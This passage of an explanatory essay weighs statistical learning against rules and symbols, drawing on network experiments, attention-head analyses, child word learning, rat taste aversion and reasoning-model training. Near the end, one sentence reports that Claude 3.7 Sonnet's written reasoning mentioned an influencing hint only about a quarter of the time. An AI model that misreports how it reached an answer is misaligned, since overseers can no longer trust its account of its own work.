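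People did better on the boards made from rules than on the metamers, but a recurrent network trained on each kind of board for two million games did better on the metamers. People beat the network on seven of the eight rules, and the network beat people on seven of the eight sets of metamers. Even some networks trained only on boards made from a rule did better on metamers, which they had never played, than on new boards made from the same rule. Three other designs, including a transformer, also did better on the metamers overall.

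There were exceptions. People did no better with true symmetry than with its metamer, and the recurrent network did better with true rectangles and crosses than with their metamers. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the metamers may have favoured the networks, because a network generated them. The metamers differ from the originals largely in what that network failed to learn, and other networks may well fail to learn the same things. People also had years of experience with rectangles, while the networks were small and had been trained only on the game. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people and these networks had different biases when they played, but weaker evidence that networks can't learn abstract rules.

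### Roles inside a language model

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) examined a network with far more training, Meta's Llama3-70B. They gave it two complete strings of random English tokens (words or fragments of words) in the ABA or ABB pattern, followed by the first two tokens of a third string. The model gave the correct last token 95% of the time. Yang and colleagues then traced the answer to three groups of attention heads.

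The first group, which Yang and colleagues call symbol abstraction heads, works at the last item of each complete string. In "ga ti ga", these heads attend from the second "ga" back to the first and pass on mainly the position of the match rather than the identity of the item. This gives the last item a role, A or B. Later in the network, symbolic induction heads attend from the end of the prompt to the last items of the complete strings and predict that the next item will have the same role. Retrieval heads then find the item that fills this role in the unfinished string. If the role is A and the string so far is "wo fe", they retrieve "wo".

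To show that the heads really carry roles, Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which an item keeps its identity but changes its role. With one complete string in place of two, a pair might look like this:

| Prompt | Pattern | Last item of the complete string | Its role | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ga ti ga, wo fe | ABA | ga | A | wo |
| ti ga ga, fe wo | ABB | ga | B | wo |

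Yang and colleagues ran the model on the second prompt and recorded a head's output at the last item of the complete string. Then they ran it on the first prompt and replaced the same head's output with the recorded one. If the head carries the item's identity, the model's answer should not change, because the item is "ga" and the correct answer is "wo" in both prompts. If it carries the role, the model should now treat the first prompt as ABB and shift towards "fe". This happened for certain heads in the early layers. They identified the symbolic induction heads by making the same replacement at the end of the prompt. For the retrieval heads, they kept the pattern the same and swapped the two items in the unfinished string.

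They also switched off the heads with the strongest effects, and as they did, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. They had to switch off almost all of the heads with the weakest effects in the same layers to cause a similar drop.

This is much better evidence than accuracy alone, because it shows that the model uses a representation of roles to produce its answer. The representation isn't perfectly abstract, since the outputs of the first two groups of heads still carry some information about the particular item. Yang and colleagues suggest this could be why language models, like people, sometimes reason better about some subjects than others.

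Yang and colleagues think the result shows that both sides were partly right. In their view, abstract thought needs symbols of some kind, as Fodor and Pylyshyn argued, but a network can acquire them through training. The middle stage is also partly statistical. Yang and colleagues describe it as predicting what comes next from the transitions earlier in the prompt, as a learner of transitional probabilities does, except that these transitions are between roles. This fits the broad reading, which already allowed a learner to count relations, but not the narrow one. However, Llama3-70B had seen all of these tokens in training, so the experiment shows that it can put familiar items into a new pattern but provides little evidence about new items.

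### How much variety does it take?

Llama3-70B learned from so much text that it is hard to say which part of its training produced these heads. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, therefore trained small transformers from scratch on only ABA and ABB strings. Each prompt had one complete string and two items of another, as in the table above.

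They averaged the network's internal activity at the third item over 1,000 ABA prompts, and again over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same items. For each of about 400 test prompts, they subtracted the average for its own pattern and added the average for the other pattern. Their measure, the flip rate, is the share of test prompts where the network then gave the answer that would be right under the opposite pattern. A high flip rate means that the network represents an item's role separately from the item itself and uses that representation to answer.

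| What Li and Webb varied | Flip rate with least variety | Flip rate with most variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | near 0% (200 examples) | 100% (100,000 or more) |
| Share of items with a fixed role | near 0% (all items) | 98% (no items) |
| Size of vocabulary | 0% (50 items) | close to 100% (500 or more) |
| Number of patterns, with 100 items | 5% (2 patterns) | 95% (10 patterns) |

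In the second row, every item was always an A or always a B in training, so a network could identify the pattern from the third item alone, without comparing items. These networks answered nearly all ordinary test prompts correctly, as the others did, but swapping the roles hardly affected them because they had learned a shortcut that the training data never penalised.

Li and Webb also removed features of the transformer that might have been responsible, and the flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher. Even a plain network without attention reached 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps. Li and Webb conclude that variety in the data matters more than architecture.

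This result is consistent with the theorem of Tupper and Shahriari, and with the proof by Boix-Adserà and colleagues that fully connected networks fail on new symbols, because Li and Webb drew the items in the test prompts from the training vocabulary. The prompts were new, but in most of the experiments every item had appeared many times in training. The exception is the first row of the table, where the vocabulary had 10,000 items. 200 training prompts with four different items each can contain at most 800 of them, so the chance that a random test prompt used only familiar items was about 0.004%. With 100,000 training prompts, each item appeared about 40 times. The rise from near 0% to 100% therefore reflects familiarity with the items as well as variety, and the failure at the low end is what Marcus would have predicted.

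The plain network also has some structure built in, because it uses the same learned code for an item in every position. What it learns about the code for "ga" in first place therefore also applies in third place. The theorem's relabelling would break that link, since it changes a letter in one place only.

In one test, Li and Webb trained networks on items with fixed roles, then reversed the roles, so that items that had only appeared as A now appeared as B. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 items failed, but networks with 10,000 passed, including those without attention. A network with separate input units for each position couldn't have passed, because the theorem also applies to items that are familiar in one position and new to another. This is the clearest case in these experiments of a network extending a pattern further than its training data required.

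However, the flip rate is limited evidence for variables. Each test contrasts only two patterns, so a single internal signal for "ABA or ABB" would be enough for a high rate. The transformers also developed only the first of the three groups of heads found in Llama3-70B, and they applied the pattern to the unfinished string by another method. How the plain network does the task is still unknown.

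### Rules that arrive late

In Li and Webb's networks with 50 or 100 items, accuracy on new prompts rose early while the flip rate stayed low. The flip rate rose sharply only after much more training. With 50 items, this took about 6.5 times as many steps as reaching high accuracy. A much smaller network, with two layers instead of twelve, took longer to become accurate, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network didn't have the capacity for the shortcut.

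The delay resembles grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues described in 2022. They trained small networks on tables of arithmetic with some entries missing. The networks soon got every training example right and nearly every missing entry wrong, and only much later began to fill in the missing entries correctly. (Li and Webb's networks, by contrast, could already answer new prompts in the early phase.)

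Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what happens inside one such network, which learned addition on a "clock" with 113 hours. On this clock, 100 + 20 is 7, because the count starts again after 113. The network turns each number into an angle, much as an hour hand does, and represents it by the angle's sine and cosine. With $\omega = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, it can then combine two numbers $a$ and $b$ by a formula from school trigonometry:

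$$\cos\big(\omega(a+b)\big) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

The sine has a matching formula. The network scores each possible answer $c$ as $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the rest. With $k = 1$, the number next to the right answer still scores about 0.998, so the network adds the scores for several values of $k$, which widens the gap between the right answer and the rest.

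This circuit grew gradually while accuracy on the missing entries was still poor. The training procedure penalised large weights, and the circuit fits the data with smaller weights than a memorised table does, so training eventually removed the table. The penalty is an inductive bias towards the rule. It can't explain the delay in Li and Webb's networks, because Li and Webb trained them without a weight penalty.

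Gradient descent on prediction errors produced the whole circuit, so this is a good example of a statistical process that produces a rule. The circuit correctly adds pairs of numbers the network has never seen together. But the network learns the angle for each number from examples that contain it, so a number missing from training would have no useful angle. The rule covers new combinations of familiar numbers, as in most of Li and Webb's tests.

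### Rules or a collection of heuristics

Finding a neat circuit in a small network doesn't show that large language models work the same way. On a rival interpretation, they get most answers right by combining many rough rules of thumb, each of which works for some inputs. Nikankin and colleagues argued for this in 2025 after studying the neurons that language models use for arithmetic. One such neuron might respond when the answer lies in a certain range and raise the probability of every number in it. Enough of these overlapping effects can single out the right sum, though no part of the model carries out addition as a procedure.

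More recent support comes from *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which tested explanations of how models judge which of two quantities is larger. To compare 900 metres with 2 kilometres, a model could convert the units and compare exactly, or it could weigh the larger number, which suggests 900 metres, against the larger unit, which suggests 2 kilometres. An account in which models combine such heuristics matched their behaviour better than the alternatives. The study didn't rule out exact computation, and it notes that one model may use both.

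In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), two simple statistics also help predict the probability a language model assigns to a word: how often short runs of words occur in text, and how similar in meaning the word is to its context. This is weaker evidence for the heuristic view, because text has these regularities and any good predictor of text will reflect them, whatever else it has learned.

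The heuristic view and the work on roles concern different tasks, and both could be right. Yang and colleagues intervened on the mechanism directly, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to behaviour, but they did so only for a very simple pattern. Arithmetic and comparing quantities offer a model many more partial regularities to exploit. Li and Webb's networks with fixed roles show how hard it can be to distinguish rules from heuristics by behaviour alone, since they were almost always right until the roles were reversed. A language model has usually been trained on every token in its tests, so testing it with familiar items in unfamiliar roles is more practical than using new syllables, as Marcus did with babies.

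## How anything can be learned from one example

Li and Webb trained small transformers on ABA and ABB strings. After 200 examples the models hardly separated an item's role from the item itself, and they did so reliably only after 100,000. Yet a rat that gets sick once after drinking something new may avoid that drink from then on, and a week after hearing a new word once, a child can sometimes pick out what it named. One event gives a learner no frequencies to compare. When a nursery teacher first asks for "the chromium tray", everything in the situation has occurred with the word exactly once, including the tray's colour, its shape and snack time.

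The Rescorla–Wagner rule can easily explain the speed of this learning, because a learning rate close to 1 takes an association from zero almost to its maximum in a single pairing. But if every cue has the same learning rate, the rule links the word to the tray's shape as strongly as to its colour. The child would then have no more reason to apply "chromium" to an olive sock than to a red tray.

### A word heard once

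Carey and Bartlett (1978), in *Acquiring a Single New Word*, tested how much children learn from hearing a word once in passing. Teachers took 19 three-year-olds aside one at a time and asked for the chromium tray, "not the red one, the chromium one". The tray was olive green, and a child could fetch it just by avoiding the red one. Seven to ten days later, another adult showed the children nine colours and asked for the chromium one.

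Eight of the 19 chose olive, but so did six of 20 children who had never heard the word, so the difference could easily be due to chance. There were other signs of learning. Eight children understood a task about which words name colours, and four of them accepted "chromium" as a colour word while rejecting the nonsense word "tearval". One child called olive "crum". Carey and Bartlett called this first, partial learning fast mapping, and found that the rest of the learning took much longer. Even after two more exposures ten weeks later, only one child had fully learned the word. Swingley (2010), in *Fast Mapping and Slow Mapping in Children's Word Learning*, rightly points out that the experiment was less successful than its fame suggests.

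In 1997, Lori Markson and Paul Bloom reported stronger results and found that fast mapping isn't limited to words. They showed children and adults six unfamiliar objects among four familiar ones. In passing, they called one object "the koba", described one as "the thing my uncle gave me", or put a sticker on one. According to *Young children retain fast mapped object labels* (Holland, Simpson and Riggs, 2015), both age groups still recognised the koba and the uncle's gift a month later, but the children could no longer place the sticker better than chance.

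Later experiments found more forgetting. Vlach and Sandhofer (2012), in *Fast mapping across time*, repeated the koba game with 54 three-year-olds and 54 students, but used the word only once and did nothing to make the object stand out. They tested a third of each group immediately, a third after a week and the rest after a month. Most children and nearly all the students in the immediate test found the koba, but far fewer did in the later tests. Holland and colleagues tested 354 children, who after a week remembered new names for objects better than chance but not new words for colours, shapes or textures.

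### Remembering is not generalising

A child who hands over the right object after a month has remembered a single event. A video camera could preserve the event better, but the recording wouldn't show what else is a koba. To generalise, the child has to decide which other objects the new information applies to.

In *Get Your Facts Right*, Holland, Mather and colleagues (2016) tested both abilities in three- and four-year-olds. The experimenter gave each child one piece of information about an unfamiliar object and checked whether the child could find that object again. The 61 children who succeeded then saw twelve new objects, two of which had the same shape as the original but a different colour or size. In one task, the experimenter asked about each object in turn, and in the other, the children picked out as many as they liked.

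| What the experimenter told the child | Found the original object | Chose only the two same-shaped objects, when asked about each | Chose only those two, when picking freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's called a modi" | 79% | 74% | 84% |
| "It's from a place called Modi" | 84% | 57% | 76% |
| "My uncle gave it to me" | 88% | 19% | 38% |

The children remembered all three kinds of information about equally well, but they generalised the name and the place of origin much more systematically than the fact about the uncle. They had heard each kind once, about the same objects, so frequency can't explain the difference. The children must already have had some idea of which facts tend to be true of a whole kind of thing. That idea was incomplete, because hardly any of them chose nothing when asked about the uncle's gift, which would have been the best answer. Holland and colleagues suggest that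 the children may have assumed an adult wouldn't ask if the answer was always no.

### One bout of illness

John Garcia and Robert Koelling found a similar selectivity in rats in 1966. As Domjan (2015) describes in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, whenever the rats licked a spout, they got water flavoured with saccharin and set off a light and a noise. The experimenters then made some rats sick, with radiation or an injection of lithium, and gave others electric shocks to the feet. In later tests, the rats that had been sick avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the opposite.

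No choice of learning rates for the separate cues and outcomes can produce this result. In its full form, the Rescorla–Wagner rule multiplies a rate for the cue by a rate for the outcome:

$$\Delta V = \alpha_{\text{cue}}\,\beta_{\text{outcome}}\Big(\lambda - \sum V\Big)$$

The taste and the light were present together, so $\beta$ and the error in brackets were the same for both. The cue with the larger $\alpha$ therefore gains more strength, whatever the outcome. If the taste gains more when illness follows, it must also gain more when shock follows. To fit the rats' behaviour, the theory needs a separate rate for each combination of cue and outcome, and an account of where those rates come from.

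The 1966 experiment used several pairings and had no control groups, so the rats' avoidance may not have depended on the pairings. A recent shock makes rats wary of any new light or noise, and illness makes them wary of new tastes, even without any pairing. Domjan and Van Miller ruled this explanation out in 1981. They paired a light or a taste with illness or shock just once for each rat. The next day, they gave each rat the illness or shock it had missed, so that all these rats had been both sick and shocked. Four days later, the rats almost completely avoided a light that had come before a shock and a taste that had come before illness. The other two pairings had no detectable effect.

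The illness can also come long after the taste. Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015), in *A molecular mechanism underlying gustatory memory trace for an association*, gave rats saccharin for the first time and injected them with lithium between one and 20 hours later. Rats learned to avoid the taste after delays of up to eight hours, but not after 20. Rats that became sick an hour before tasting the saccharin didn't learn to avoid it.

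Kalat and Rozin (1973), in *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats*, argue that over those hours the rats learn that the taste is safe, rather than forgetting it. A rat that has drunk something once, even three weeks earlier, is slower to learn an aversion to it, so it must remember the taste. In their main test, some rats drank a new solution half an hour before being poisoned, while others drank it four hours before and again half an hour before. The second group learned a weaker aversion. If the problem were fading memory, their aversion should have been at least as strong, since both groups had tasted the solution equally recently. The result was the same in all four versions of the experiment, one of which used shorter delays.

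So even this single-trial learning seems to have a statistical side, because hours without illness count against the taste as a cause. But the rats start with a very strong assumption about what makes them ill, which can mislead them, and people can make the same mistake. *Classical Conditioning* recounts that the psychologist Martin Seligman became ill the night after eating steak with béarnaise sauce and couldn't stand the sauce afterwards, even though the cause turned out to be flu. Strong assumptions let a learner generalise from one example just as quickly when they are wrong as when they are right.

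### Structure from evolution

The rats' assumption most likely comes from evolution. Poison usually comes in food, which has a taste, and takes time to act, so a rat that blamed its last meal would have survived more often than one that blamed a passing noise. Gemberling and Domjan reported in 1982 that even one-day-old rats associate taste with illness and the feel of a surface with shock. Adult laboratory rats might have learned from their many meals that tastes go with feelings in the stomach, but one-day-old rats have had little chance to.

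The longest delay at which animals still learn also varies between species. Lyu and Mizunami (2022), in *Conditioned taste aversion in the cricket Gryllus bimaculatus*, found that crickets avoided sugar water if they had drunk it five to ten minutes before a lithium injection, but not if they had drunk it an hour before. We would expect this if evolution had fitted the learning to each animal's needs, though the species may also differ in how long they remember a taste.

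Innate structure of this kind could also help with the listening task. A newborn's brain responds to immediate repetition, so repetition would be easy to notice after one string. But evolution can't have prepared anyone for the word "chromium" or for the letters of an unfamiliar alphabet. An innate bias that helped with those would have to be much more general, such as an expectation that a new noun names a kind of object. Showing that such a bias is innate is much harder, because by the age of three a child has heard millions of words.

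### A library of parts

After seeing a letter from an unfamiliar alphabet once, people can usually recognise it in someone else's handwriting. In 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum built a program that does the same by representing each character as a procedure for drawing it. The procedure specifies the number of strokes, the small pen movements that make up each stroke, and where the strokes join. A second stage adds the variation between drawings of the same character.

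The program first learned from 30 alphabets which movements are common, how they tend to follow one another, and how much people's drawings vary. When it sees one drawing of a new character, it infers the procedures most likely to have produced it. The parts of the new character may all be familiar, so the program only has to learn from the single example how they fit together.

*AHA! an 'Artificial Hippocampal Algorithm' for Episodic Machine Learning* (2019) describes the standard test. The program sees 20 characters from a new alphabet, each drawn once by the same person, and has to find the one that matches a drawing by someone else. If $I_c$ is the example of character $c$ and $I_{\text{new}}$ is the drawing to be matched, the program chooses

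$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c\, P(I_{\text{new}} \mid I_c)$$

which is the character whose example makes the new drawing most probable. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. According to *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), the program was wrong 3.3% of the time, or about 13 times in the 400 trials. People in the 2015 study were wrong about 4.5% of the time.

This version of the task was difficult for neural networks for years, although many did well on an easier one in which the 20 characters came from different alphabets. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) reports that the 2015 program had held the record among networks and programs trained without altered copies of the characters. The paper's network, designed to compare two drawings piece by piece, then beat that record.

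The comparison with ordinary networks wasn't entirely fair. *Attentive Recurrent Comparators* (2017) points out that the program used recordings of people's pen strokes, while most networks saw only finished images. Lake and his colleagues also built in the idea that characters consist of strokes that join in certain ways. The program learned from data which strokes were likely, but its training could not have led it to represent characters as anything other than strokes. Yang and Piantadosi's program also combines learned and built-in structure, since it can discover the ABA rule because its designers gave it variables.

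### Learning how to learn

Meta-learning tries to get more of this structure from training. Engineers train a network on a very large number of small tasks, called episodes, as follows:

1. They generate an episode, which contains a few study examples and a question about them.
2. The network reads the examples and the question, and produces an answer. Its weights don't change while it does this.
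3. A loss function scores the answer, and gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the network would have done slightly better.
4. The engineers discard the episode and generate another, in which the same symbols may mean something different.

In symbols, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{episodes}}\big[-\log p_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{study examples})\big]$$

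Memorising the answers from one episode doesn't help with the next, so the network improves only by getting better at using the study examples. After training, the engineers freeze the weights and give the network a task it has never seen.

Lake and Baroni used this method to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint that networks don't combine familiar parts systematically. Baroni gives a simple example in *Can neural networks learn fast, like children do?*, written for ICREA, the Catalan research institution where he works. A network that has learned "twice" and then learns the new verb "to tiktok" can immediately interpret "to tiktok twice". In their experiment, invented words stood for coloured circles or for operations on them, and the network had to work out the meanings from a few examples and apply them in new combinations. If the examples showed that "dax" meant a red circle and "fep"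 meant "three times", then "dax fep" meant three red circles.

On a set of words and meanings that was new to both, people gave the right answer about 81% of the time and the network about 82%. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) reports that, of seven models, only this one was both as systematic and as flexible as people. Its flexibility is less impressive because Lake and Baroni included typical human mistakes in the training episodes. The network also failed on test sentences with kinds of structure it hadn't practised. But its success on new combinations is strong evidence against the claim that an ordinary network can't learn to be systematic.

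Lake and Baroni's episodes were artificial, so Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, tried the method on the language children hear. They took transcripts of adults talking to children and collected sentences that used the same uncommon word. Each episode contained five such sentences, with the word replaced by the same placeholder in every episode. In their example, the network might read that Susie learned to do something last winter and that people do it on snowy mountains, and then have to predict another sentence about skiing. Between episodes, it also practised predicting ordinary sentences.

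The training set had 7,790 words to learn in this way and 5.8 million words and other tokens in total, roughly what a child hears in a year. Wang and colleagues tested the network on four words it had never learned, giving it four sentences that used each one. The network then had to decide which of the four words belonged in another sentence. Like the handwriting program, it chose the set of examples that made the new one most probable. It was right 72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Llama-3 8B, a language model trained on far more text, scored 71%. With a broader set of texts, the network scored 77% and Llama-3 8B scored 78%.

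This shows that learning new words quickly doesn't require the enormous amounts of text that companies use to train language models. It is weaker evidence about children, who don't hear a placeholder whenever there is a word to learn, or hear the same year of speech repeatedly. The network also had four examples of each word, and no objects to connect the word with. It could have got some answers right from the topic alone, since a sentence about snow is more likely to be about skiing than about cooking.

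### Learning from a prompt

Large language models can do something similar even though most of their training isn't divided into episodes. Ordinary text may serve the same purpose as episodes. A news report introduces a name and then repeats it, and a textbook defines a term and then uses it, so a network that uses earlier text will predict later text better.

Suppose someone gives a language model two sentences containing the invented verb "to dax" and asks for a third. The model turns each fragment of the prompt into a list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them layer by layer. Attention heads carry information from the examples to the end of the prompt, as they did with the ABA strings in Llama3-70B. The examples therefore affect the activations from which the model predicts its next word. The weights don't change, so removing the examples from the prompt removes their effect.

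Whether this counts as learning depends partly on the definition. If learning requires a lasting change in the learner, the model hasn't learned anything. But De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors define learning by the effect of regularities on behaviour, and the pattern in the prompt does change the model's behaviour. The effect is temporary, but that isn't a good reason to exclude it. Vlach and Sandhofer's results suggest that three-year-olds often forget within a week which object is the koba, and it would be odd to say that those who forget never learned the word.

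A better objection is that the model only applies what it learned in training, as a pocket calculator applies a fixed procedure to new numbers. The weights do stay fixed, but training didn't determine what "dax" means. The model gets the meaning from the prompt and can then use the word in sentences the prompt didn't contain. It makes sense to call this learning, as long as we distinguish it from the training that made it possible.

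### Was the real learning done beforehand?

A defender of the statistical theory can reply that nobody learns from one example alone. On this view, the child, the handwriting program and the language model all did their statistical learning earlier, and the last example only completes it. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum's model shows how this could work. After seeing many bags of marbles, it can infer the colour of a whole new bag from one marble.

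Studies of children give this reply some support. Carey and Bartlett cite a 1978 dissertation by Rice about 11 children, the same age as theirs, who knew no colour words. The children needed 85 trials on average to learn to call red things "red". Seven of them then needed another 430 trials on average to learn to tell red from green by name, and the other four still couldn't do it after 1,000. But in the chromium study, children who knew only a few colour words learned as much from one exposure as those who knew nine or more. Rice's task was more demanding, and her children may have been slower learners. Still, the first colour word may be so hard to learn because the child also has to discover that words can name colours.

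Training can also create a bias directly. Linda Smith and her colleagues reported in 2002 that toddlers who spent several weeks learning names for groups of objects with the same shape then needed only one example to extend a new name to other objects of that shape. The study was small, but it is the right kind of experiment because it changes earlier learning and measures the effect on later learning. *What does it take to learn a word* argues more broadly that simple, general processes can explain fast word learning because the language children hear is so richly structured.

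Anyone who makes this reply must nevertheless give up the narrow reading. A child can't learn anything about "chromium" from contingencies between "red" and red things, so the earlier learning helps only if it produced something more general, such as the knowledge that a word of this sort names a colour. The broad reading allows for that, but its defenders then have to explain how a learner gets from particular words to general knowledge about words. In the meta-learning experiments, researchers made this step easier by choosing the episodes, and a learner trained on different tasks would have acquired different biases.

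The reply also doesn't work for the newborn rats, because their ancestors didn't learn the connection between food and illness and pass it on. Rats that happened to have the bias left more offspring. One could describe natural selection as a statistical process, since it favoured animals whose expectations matched how often food made their ancestors ill, but calling this learning changes the question from how animals learn to how they evolved.

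The reply also risks becoming impossible to refute, because everyone has had some earlier experience that a theorist could credit for a quick success. To avoid this, its defenders have to identify the experience in advance and predict who will fail without it, as Smith and her colleagues did for shape. For the listening task, they would have to specify which experiences make "same at both ends" a better guess than "begins with ga" after a single string, and show that listeners without those experiences need to hear more strings.

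## What reasoning adds to what was learned from data

People can also reach a conclusion without seeing any new examples. Take a plain grid of eight squares by eight and remove two opposite corners, which leaves 62 squares. A domino covers two neighbouring squares, so 31 dominoes have exactly the right area. Someone who tried to cover the grid with them would fail every time, and after a thousand failures they would have good reason to suspect that it was impossible. But they could also prove it:

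1. Colour the squares alternately black and white, as on a chessboard.
2. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.
3. Neighbouring squares always differ in colour, so each domino covers one square of each colour.
4. So 31 dominoes would cover 31 squares of each colour. The grid doesn't have 31 of each, so they can't cover it.

Anyone who follows these steps knows something about every possible arrangement of the dominoes without having tried any. If that counts as learning, people can learn some things without new observations and without getting them from a contingency. Defenders of the statistical view reply that the idea of colouring the squares does not follow from any rule of logic. They say people think of it because they have learned from experience that similar tricks work.

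### A conclusion without new observations

John Stuart Mill, an associationist, tried in 1843 to trace deduction back to experience. He argued that our real evidence that Socrates is mortal is the deaths of other people, and that "all men are mortal" is only a record of those deaths. This account works quite well for Socrates but badly for the dominoes, because the domino proof doesn't depend on a record of failed attempts. Mill also thought that arithmetic came from experience, but even if he was right, that would be experience of counting, not of placing dominoes on this grid.

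Bayesian theories have a different difficulty. If a set of premises $A$ entails a conclusion $C$, the rules of probability require that

$$P(C) \ge P(A)$$

A Bayesian learner who was certain of the premises would therefore already be certain of the conclusion, without going through the proof. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. Because of it, the most exact theory behind the broad reading does not account for what a person gains from the four steps. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues partly fixed this in 2016 with a procedure that assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and revises them as proofs arrive. It would give each possible value of a distant digit of π a probability of about 10% until someone calculated the digit. This approach treats such results as data like any other, but they still have to come from a calculation or a proof.

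A defender can also say that deduction isn't learning. De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors's definition supports this, because someone who works out a proof with their eyes shut isn't responding to any regularity in the environment. This saves the claim, but the claim then covers less of what people come to know. In ordinary English, the person with the dominoes has learned that they won't fit.

### What experience contributes to the proof

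Steps 2 to 4 follow from what comes before, and anyone can check them. Step 1, colouring the grid, is a choice among countless permissible moves, such as numbering the squares or starting from the corners. Someone who has seen other colouring puzzles will try colouring early.

Learned preferences of this kind greatly shorten a search. Suppose a proof takes eight steps and there are ten things to try at each, which gives 100 million possible sequences. A solver whose experience leads it to the right choice half the time at each step will get all eight right about once in 256 attempts.

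So the reply is right about how people find proofs, but it doesn't explain why a proof is conclusive. Colouring would settle this puzzle even if it had been useless in the last 999, because whether a proof is conclusive doesn't depend on how often its method has worked.

The ability to recognise a valid step might be learned too. Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 that this ability can't consist only of accepting more premises. In his story, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument and asks Achilles to add another premise, which says that the conclusion follows from them. It then asks for a premise linking that one to the conclusion, and so on forever. At some point a reasoner has to go from the premises to the conclusion. But statistical training could produce a system that does this, and so can deduce, just as it produced the network that adds numbers on a clock.

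A learner could even get the result about dominoes from data, by seeing many 64-square grids with two squares removed, each labelled "can be covered" or "can't". The mathematician Ralph Gomory proved that dominoes can always cover the rest if the two squares differ in colour. Whichever square is removed first, 32 of the 63 choices for the second therefore leave a grid that dominoes can cover, so the position of one square alone doesn't help predict the label. A learner who counted how often the two colours matched under each label would soon find the rule. The learner would still need an assumption to extend the rule to a grid of a thousand squares by a thousand, whereas the proof that dominoes can't cover a grid missing two opposite corners works there unchanged.

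### How a reasoning model works

Current reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem before answering, combine learned preferences with explicit steps. They begin with the usual training on prediction. Engineers then add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described one influential method in 2025, when it published its R1 model. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The procedure then compares each attempt with the others:

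$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If four of 16 attempts at a problem are right, each right one gets a value of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Gradient descent makes the words in an attempt more probable when the attempt's value is positive and less probable when the value is negative. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

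This reinforcement learning is close to Thorndike's Law of Effect, with a correct answer in place of the cat's escape from the box. The model doesn't need worked solutions. DeepSeek trained one version without any, and its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models without this training could solve at least as many problems given enough attempts. For the models they tested, reinforcement learning seems mainly to have increased the likelihood of successful lines of reasoning that the models could already produce occasionally.

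A trained model writes out its working when used, and each piece it writes becomes part of the input for the next. This lets it build on intermediate results, which can make an otherwise hopeless problem easy, as with parity. It can also try several approaches, run programs and test the results.

A checker makes rare successes useful. If one attempt in 10,000 gives a valid proof, 30,000 attempts will include at least one valid proof about 95% of the time, and the checker will find it. With a proof checker such as Lean, the model writes its proof in a formal language, and a small program accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

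| Stage | What happens | Does it extract a regularity from data? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on prediction | Weights change to fit text | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Weights change to favour successful attempts | Yes, about which steps tend to lead to right answers |
| Working out | The model writes steps, with fixed weights | Sometimes, if the prompt contains examples with a pattern |
| Search | The model makes many attempts | Only if later attempts use the results of earlier ones |
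| Testing a program on examples | A computer compares its output with what happened | It tests a proposed regularity |
| Checking a formal proof | A computer applies fixed rules | No |

The model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show which of these things it did. In tests Anthropic published in 2025, when a hint had influenced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. But a formal proof that passes the checker is valid however the model found it.

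### Familiar patterns

Many researchers have suspected that models only appear to reason while following patterns they have seen before. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this by altering school mathematics problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis, presumably because numbers in such problems usually matter. Adding such irrelevant details lowered scores by up to 65%.

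A second Apple study, in 2025, tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable length, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs one at a time. The models did well on short versions and failed completely on long ones, even when the prompt explained the method. Critics pointed out that a tower of 15 discs takes 32,767 moves, more than the models could fit in their output, and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

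These tests are good evidence that the models of the time relied on the usual form of a problem. But those models are now several generations old, and altered problems lose their value as tests once they appear in later training data.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on ordinary work tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

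This fits the view that models depend on what is familiar, but people also reuse ideas most of the time. The models' reliance on first attempts may matter more. In mathematics, a checker can reject a bad attempt and have the model try again, but no program can check whether a research report addresses the right question.

### Proofs nobody had written

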